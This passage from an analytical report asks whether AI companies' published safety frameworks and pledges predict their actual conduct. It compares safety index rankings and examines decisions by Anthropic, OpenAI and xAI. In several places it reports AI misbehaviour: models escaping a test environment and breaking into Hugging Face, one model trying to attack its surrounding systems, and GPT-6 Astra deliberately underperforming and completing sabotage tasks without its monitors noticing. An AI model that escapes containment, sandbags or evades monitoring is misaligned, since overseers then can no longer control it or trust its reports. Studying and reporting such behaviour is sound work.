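| Company | Statement rank | Overall rank | Squared difference | Rank in the two domains | Squared difference |
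|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 4 | 6.25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Z.ai | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 7.5 | 6 | 2.25 | 5.5 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek | 7.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Mistral | 7.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Total | | | 26.5 | | 30 |

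For nine companies, the standard formula is 1 − (6 × the total) / 720, where 720 is 9 × (81 − 1). This gives 1 − 159/720, or 0.78, for the overall scores and 1 − 180/720, or 0.75, for the two domains. The formula is slightly off when there are ties, and the exact method gives 0.77 and 0.73.

The correlation hardly changes without the four document-heavy domains if Risk Assessment and Current Harms are averaged. Separately, though, the correlation is 0.89 for Risk Assessment and only 0.43 for Current Harms.

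*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a set of ratings by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the March 2026 update, Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Meta ranked just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta explained its threat scenarios more fully and Google used more phrases like "if deemed necessary". The ratings used Anthropic's text from before its February 2026 rewrite, which helps to explain why Anthropic came first.

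| Index measure | Correlation with the four tests | Correlation with SaferAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Risk Assessment and Current Harms | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Risk Assessment alone | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Current Harms alone | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The four companies without frameworks tie for last in the SaferAI column. The correlations are somewhat higher, but the pattern is the same. Companies with stronger statements do much more publicly documented testing, but their products are only somewhat less harmful.

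### How little nine companies can prove

The institute chose the nine companies for their prominence, so they aren't a random sample. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. For Current Harms, the interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.85, which includes zero.

Changing a few points matters less. Giving Anthropic another point for also writing a separate compliance framework with its own capability tiers would raise the overall correlation from 0.77 to 0.82. Giving Z.ai and Mistral a point each for signing at Seoul would lower it to 0.75.

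The correlation depends much more on which companies are compared. Among the five with frameworks, the correlation between the four tests and the overall score falls to 0.41. Most of the original 0.77 therefore comes from the gap between companies that have a framework and companies that don't. All five companies with frameworks are American or have an American parent, and the other four are Chinese or French. The two groups work under different laws and face different expectations from customers and critics. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effect of having a framework from the effect of being American.

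### The companies that don't fit

OpenAI scores 5 points on the four tests and Google DeepMind 3, but their grades are identical in Risk Assessment and Current Harms. OpenAI's lead in the overall ranking comes mainly from the domains for frameworks, existential safety and governance. Letter grades hide small differences, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reported that OpenAI led Risk Assessment with 2.54. Still, a reader judging the two companies by their promises would expect a bigger difference in how they test their models and what harm those models do.

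The results for Z.ai and Alibaba fit even less well with the idea that statements predict conduct. Neither company has published a framework, yet both got a C- for Current Harms, while Meta got a D-. Alibaba's model came first, with 0.98 out of 1, on HELM Safety, a Stanford test of whether models resist requests involving violence, fraud and similar harms. Z.ai's model came first on AIR-Bench, another Stanford test, which checks whether models refuse requests that laws or company policies forbid.

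The comparison with Meta is not entirely fair, though, because the institute had no results for Meta's Muse Spark on any of its four sets of safety benchmarks. The reviewers had to rely on other evidence. One cited a $375 million penalty after a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers and endangering children. Meta's framework, like xAI's, concentrates on catastrophes, so it doesn't address harm to children who use chatbots.

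Chinese law may explain some of Z.ai's and Alibaba's results. Developers there must label AI-generated content and have their services assessed for security before launch, whatever they have promised. The Future of Life Institute attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation. But DeepSeek got a D- under the same national laws, so regulation can't be the whole explanation.

Mistral came last overall. It told the news agency AFP that the Index didn't suit its approach to developing models, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. That objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one for preventing users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard to do with open weights. But Mistral's model also had the worst average on all four sets of benchmarks. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which also release their best models openly, both did better.

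xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the two most recent editions, even though it had published a fuller framework in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had given it 1.17, compared with 0.65 in 2026. Some of the fall may come from changes in the evidence. The 2026 edition added an indicator for major incidents, which counted against xAI after the Grok image scandal, and xAI didn't return the survey. The reviewers' material also listed its August 2025 framework and missed the December revision. Even so, it is hard to imagine a better-written framework making up for the scandal.

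The benchmark results can also be used to check the two numerical limits xAI had at the time. On a test of dangerous virology questions, where lower is better, Grok 4.3 scored 43.9, close to Anthropic's 42.3 and far below OpenAI's 84 and Google DeepMind's 99.5. xAI had promised to limit answers to such questions, so the promise may have helped, or xAI may already have been good at this when it made the promise. On MASK, the honesty test, Grok scored 48.3, just within xAI's 50% limit. Z.ai had set no limit, and its model scored 15.8.

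### When every company makes the same promise

The Index compares companies that made different statements. A study of the commitments companies made to the White House from 2023 is more useful because all the companies in it made essentially the same eight promises. If the wording of a promise determined conduct, the companies should have had similar scores.

Companies with stronger statements did not score better in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Meta scored 67%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

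The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the promises better. That would be screening, the opposite of the Business Roundtable case, where the original signatories had worse records than their peers. But the White House chose which companies to approach first, so the timing may reflect its priorities as much as the companies' sincerity.

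The highest average, 92%, was for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks only because they don't make models that produce either. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

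Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% fits its company scores.) Eleven companies, including Meta, got zero, and none got full marks. The study can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that protects its weights well but keeps quiet about how, since a detailed description could help a thief. So the low scores may not be evidence against the idea that companies take better care of dangers to themselves than to others, even though a stolen model is a serious loss to its owner.

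### Paperwork, size and advocacy

Both studies depend on what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, and gave Meta a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations. The Index's reviewers also considered outside evidence, including the jury's finding against Meta. But the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

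Statements probably correlate so strongly with Risk Assessment because both depend on what companies publish. The domain is meant to judge the tests companies have run, but reviewers learn about most of those tests from system cards, and a company that publishes a detailed framework usually publishes a detailed system card too. The F grades for Z.ai and Alibaba may mean that they don't test for dangerous abilities or that they don't publish the results.

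The overall score is also partly circular. One of its six domains grades the safety frameworks themselves, so a company with a stronger text scores higher even if its conduct is no better. The Information Sharing domain gives credit for signing the EU code and the Seoul commitments, and for leaders who speak publicly about extreme risks. SaferAI's ratings have the same problem, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the frameworks domain. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so a good impression of Anthropic's policy could have influenced its grades in other domains.

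Size might explain some of the pattern, since a rich company can pay for both policy writers and testers. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon, averaged 74%. The other ten companies averaged 41%. But Apple and Nvidia are very large, and they scored 13% and 50%. Apple's score may be low because it had signed only five months before the cut-off, but Nvidia had signed earlier. In the Index, Anthropic scores higher than Google and Meta, which have far more money.

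Being at the frontier explains the safety scores better than company size does. The institute's reviewers named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the companies racing hardest towards more capable AI, and the same four hold the top places for safety. A company with a very capable model has more dangerous abilities to test for and gets more questions about them from journalists and officials. It might therefore both write a stronger framework and test more thoroughly, without either causing the other.

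The evaluators also have their own agenda. In the institute's announcement of the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which also campaigns for AI regulation. Another, Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which goes well beyond what is written in their frameworks.

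None of this makes the grades wrong, and most of the reviewers are academics with relevant expertise. A general dislike of AI companies would lower every company's grade without changing the ranking. But one indicator measures whether companies endorsed a statement, promoted by the institute, against building superintelligence, and another covers their positions on safety laws. Indicators like these can change the ranking because companies that agree with the institute score higher on them.

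### Are stated commitments an "unreliable proxy"?

The Future of Life Institute called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", a much harsher conclusion than a correlation of 0.77 would suggest. It based this on a gap between the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI and their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

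The correlation and the conclusion can both be right, because a company can do much less than it promises and still do more than one that promises nothing. Statements could then help readers tell the leaders from the rest while still misleading them about how safe the leaders are.

The institute's evidence from companies' policy positions is weaker than the rest. Its reviewers described Google as "largely uncooperative on policy" despite Hassabis's public concern about AI, and criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53. But someone can take the dangers seriously and still think a particular law is bad. The institute campaigns for such laws, so it is likely to see opposition to them as hypocrisy, even when it may only be disagreement.

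The findings on whistleblowers are more convincing because they compare written policies with what happened to people. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies for protecting employees who report problems. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but Meta had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. This decoupling occurred both near the top of the table and lower down.

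Anthropic's score is harder to interpret. Between the two editions it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and one reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet its overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66. If the score measures conduct well, Anthropic behaved about as carefully after weakening its promise as before, as screening would predict. But the evidence ended barely three months after the change, and a promise to pause has no visible effect until a company has a model that would trigger it.

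## Did any commitment change a decision?

A few commitments probably changed decisions, but the effects were small. Anthropic's 2023 policy led it to protect Claude Opus 4 more heavily than its earlier models, and OpenAI's framework led it to tighten the security around GPT-6 Astra. Neither release seems to have been delayed by more than a few weeks. The companies did not stand by two promises that could have required far greater sacrifices: OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment research and Anthropic's promise to pause.

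A company that kept a promise might have made the same decision without it. For each decision, it helps to ask what the promise's wording required, what the company gave up, and whether competitors with weaker promises acted differently.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had promised them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 clearly did better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic still couldn't say whether the model had crossed that threshold.

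Anthropic's policy required the stronger safeguards for any model the company hadn't yet shown to be far enough below the threshold, according to its own summary in *Activating ASL-3 protections*. So although Anthropic called its decision precautionary, once the tests came back unclear it had to either apply the safeguards or hold the model back. If the rule had covered only proven danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with its old safeguards and carried on testing.

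The safeguards were substantial. Separate AI models called constitutional classifiers read each conversation and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past all the defences. To protect the weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its servers. For example, if the weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and the limit were one gigabyte a minute (both invented numbers), a thief would need about 33 hours to copy them, giving the security team time to notice.

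This required engineering work and a "moderate" amount of extra computing power from Anthropic, and some legitimate users' questions were wrongly blocked. Anthropic didn't report a launch delay. It had begun preparing after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, because test results suggested the next one might come close to the threshold. So the policy seems to have made Anthropic start the safety work earlier, which is arguably better than making it release the model later.

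Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, objected that Anthropic released the model without the detailed warning tests for the next level, ASL-4, that its 2023 policy had promised. Anthropic's spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month as the release, so it kept the main rule and trimmed parts it wasn't ready to meet.

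Other developers soon took similar steps. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described stronger protections in June 2025 as its models approached its threshold for biology. By August, xAI said it was filtering requests about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic might therefore have eventually done something similar without a policy. But it moved first, before it had proof, and built the safeguards its policy described, so the policy probably affected when it acted and how thoroughly.

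### Keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the Future of Life Institute, it had also found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

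The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, so Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its strongest model.

Anthropic's written commitments to delay don't explain this. By April, it had already replaced its promise to pause, and its remaining commitments depended on how much a model could speed up AI research, so skill at hacking didn't trigger them. Anthropic went further than they required, which suggests that it was careful for other reasons. It may have worried about the harm itself, or about the consequences for the company if its product helped somebody hack into hospitals.

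OpenAI soon had a model of similar ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. Since February, OpenAI had been launching models that it treated as High risk for cybersecurity, the level below Critical, and strengthening the safeguards each time. So the two companies faced much the same danger, and the one that had just weakened its promises restricted access more.

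By autumn, giving defenders early access had become fairly common. Google did so with Gemini 4 Argon without having promised to. This makes it hard to credit the practice to any company's commitment.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

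These limits restrict what a customer can do with a model and don't affect how fast Anthropic builds the next one, so they aren't a safety-first development commitment. They are still a good test of whether the company keeps its word, because the Pentagon is a powerful customer and Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by quietly changing its terms. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards, and Altman said it contained similar limits, so the two companies may have disagreed less about the principle than about how much protection a contract had to give.

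The institute's reviewers also objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists pressed Amodei about the company's possible role, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

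That answer may be correct, but it shows how narrow the limit is. Anthropic objected to weapons that act without a human, but an AI can still do much of the work of selecting a target before a human approves the strike. A company also can't tell whether a customer respects its limits if it can't see how the customer uses the model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned all military uses, and all four loosened their bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic then accepted a real loss to keep a much smaller promise than the one it had given up over two years.

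### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over four years, and few safety promises have specified both an amount and a timeframe.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because the words "to date" fixed it at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the total.

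Even so, according to a May 2024 Fortune report, the team never received anything close to its share, and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

That summer Altman repeated the 20% figure, but now described it as a share for safety efforts across the whole company. This version is easier to meet because a company can count abuse monitoring and ordinary product testing as safety efforts, whereas the Superalignment team was working on a problem that no customer was paying OpenAI to solve. The original four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI could say that it still has time. Without published accounts, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it has met either version.

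The pledge failed, at least as a promise to that team. It did not require any launch to be delayed if the researchers went without chips. The managers who decided on their requests could instead give the chips to a product team, which would have something to sell a few months later.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic removed its unconditional promise in February 2026, about two months before it announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic changed its policy to accommodate Mythos. The company gave other reasons, and the policy had never focused on cyberattacks.

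One of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its requirements comes close to an admission that they were about to constrain it. Anthropic said that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards required at higher levels. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to stop if it couldn't build them. If it had expected to meet the requirements comfortably, it would have had much less reason to rewrite them.

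The new policy faced a test of sorts in August. Anthropic published a 186-page report and said its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. A few days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

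Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were good enough. The old promise would also have left that judgement to Anthropic, so it might not have led to a pause in August either. But the promise was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult, and it failed in that simpler sense because Anthropic withdrew it when the company expected that difficulty.

### What OpenAI did when Astra became "Critical"

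In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. It has stronger security than the network Mythos Preview broke into, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

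The AI Security Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The results therefore support OpenAI's view that Astra is extremely capable, but they don't show whether an ordinary user could get it to attack anyone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI hadn't yet worked those out. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

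| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Disclosed that models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the incident |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise the framework |
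| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days |

OpenAI slowed development of Astra but never fully halted it, and continued the work that met the new security rules. OpenAI could answer that in early August it only suspected the model was Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it was sure. Acting on a suspicion was responsible. But OpenAI also decides when a suspicion becomes a rating, so it can avoid a halt by specifying the safeguards before it confirms the rating.

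It's also unclear what standard the safeguards had to meet. OpenAI described them in some detail, but the 2025 framework contained no Critical standard to compare them with. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained that the 2025 text's sections on safeguards generally did not specify the level of assurance required, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are needed, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

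The framework was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. Even a company with no framework would probably have paused after an embarrassing accident.

Other measures seem to follow from the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August, once the company thought Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring it had required only in training and testing to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI also applied its strictest security rules to all work with Astra, and on 18 August a significant number of research tasks were still waiting to meet them. These are probably the clearest cases at any of the six companies of a capability threshold changing what staff could do.

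OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. OpenAI seems to have provided this computing power, but the Superalignment team reportedly never got its promised share. The reason may be that some of the research couldn't resume until the monitoring was in place, whereas OpenAI could keep launching products while its alignment researchers waited for chips.

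The delay was short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning and two days after the formal rating. It had evidence that Astra was safer than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. When OpenAI recreated conditions like those of the Hugging Face incident, without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

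But OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra was also harder to monitor. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being noticed, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI was relying on monitoring as one of its protections for the release. The company deserves credit for publishing this, and in its other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A company that put safety first in every doubtful case might still have waited for better monitors.

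OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was a modest commercial sacrifice, since all other paying users could soon use the rest of the model.

OpenAI was already rewriting the framework during these events. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that much of the document dated from 2023, when a Critical model was still hypothetical. Rules written that early probably need revision. The new version will show whether OpenAI still has to halt development when a model passes a threshold before the safeguards exist.

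### Who can make a company keep its word?

Employees are often the first to know when a company breaks a promise, and AI companies need them badly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. Several senior people had already left by then, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. If Freedman is right, OpenAI paused partly because it feared losing staff, although its framework was meant to prompt such a pause.

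Two more resignations followed that autumn. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, responded by estimating the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. He therefore shared much of Coxon's concern about the future.

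David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI did slow down in August. But Robinson had seen how the company prepared the documents that outsiders use to judge such claims, so his criticism is hard to dismiss.

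The public can learn about a problem when someone resigns. Without Leike and the other people who talked, few outsiders would have known that the Superalignment team was short of chips. But a resignation also removes someone who might have objected to the next decision, and the company can hire someone more comfortable with how it works. Staff who stay and complain take a risk too, if Devin Kim's allegations against xAI are true.

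Boards have less visible influence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was due to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Six months later, Lovely found only four directors listed on Anthropic's website and thought the trust had fallen short.

Before 2026, an accusation that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments would only have embarrassed the company, but the law has begun to matter more. In February 2026, weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a new coding model without following those commitments. OpenAI disputed this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. A fine of that size wouldn't worry OpenAI much, but a finding that it had broken the law might worry its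 customers and future shareholders.

That June, within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security under export-control rules. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. No developer's framework is known to have stopped a frontier model that was already on the market. But officials weren't enforcing a promise, and they would have had the same powers if Anthropic had never published a safety policy.

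### Did legal deadlines move the companies that promised little?

If companies act only when somebody obliges them to, their safety frameworks should appear just before deadlines. To a large extent they did.

| Deadline | What was due | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, a summit in Paris | Safety frameworks from the companies that had signed at Seoul; no legal penalty | Meta published its first framework, xAI its first draft and Google its second version that month; Mistral and Z.ai published nothing |
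| 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 | A published framework, which the company must follow by law | xAI revised its framework two days earlier |
| 2 August 2026, when the European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Compliance with the Act, for example by following the Code of Practice | Google and Meta revised their frameworks in April, xAI on 30 June and Anthropic in July |

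xAI is the clearest example. It had promised very little but produced a document in time for all three dates. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a framework in 2023, before anyone asked them to. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 version when the European date passed.

SSI, which is exempt from California's publishing rule, has apparently never published a framework, and Mistral and Z.ai ignored a deadline that carried no penalty. Google and Anthropic update their frameworks often, so some of the revisions must have fallen near a deadline by chance. But xAI is unlikely to have finished on 30 December by chance.

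The deadlines led companies to publish documents, but not necessarily strict ones. Google weakened its sentence about pausing in the version it published for the Paris summit, and xAI dropped both of its numerical limits in the version that follows the European code.

California's law may have encouraged this. When a company can break the law by breaking its own framework, each specific promise in the framework becomes a legal risk, and a lawyer might sensibly advise the company to promise less. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons and had probably been considering the change for some time, so the law may not have influenced the decision. A law that set minimum thresholds itself would avoid this problem.

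### Bound, not bound, or impossible to tell

The verdicts below are judgements about whether the company would probably have acted differently without the commitment. The one on Astra is the most open to dispute. A reader could argue that OpenAI broke its promise, if "halt further development" means all development, or that the promise made no difference, if the Hugging Face break-in fully explains what OpenAI did.

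| Decision | What was at stake for the company | Did the commitment bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Engineering work, extra computing power, some blocked customers | Yes, probably |
| Anthropic's limits on Claude Mythos Preview | About two months of general sales | Cannot tell; its commitments to delay didn't require this |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | A government contract | Yes, but the limit was narrow |
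| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Chips that could go to products | No |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Possibly its place at the frontier | No; Anthropic withdrew it |
| OpenAI's response to Astra's Critical rating | Weeks of delayed research, costly monitoring | In part |
| xAI's publication of safety frameworks | Little, since it chose its own thresholds | Yes for the timing, because of outside deadlines |
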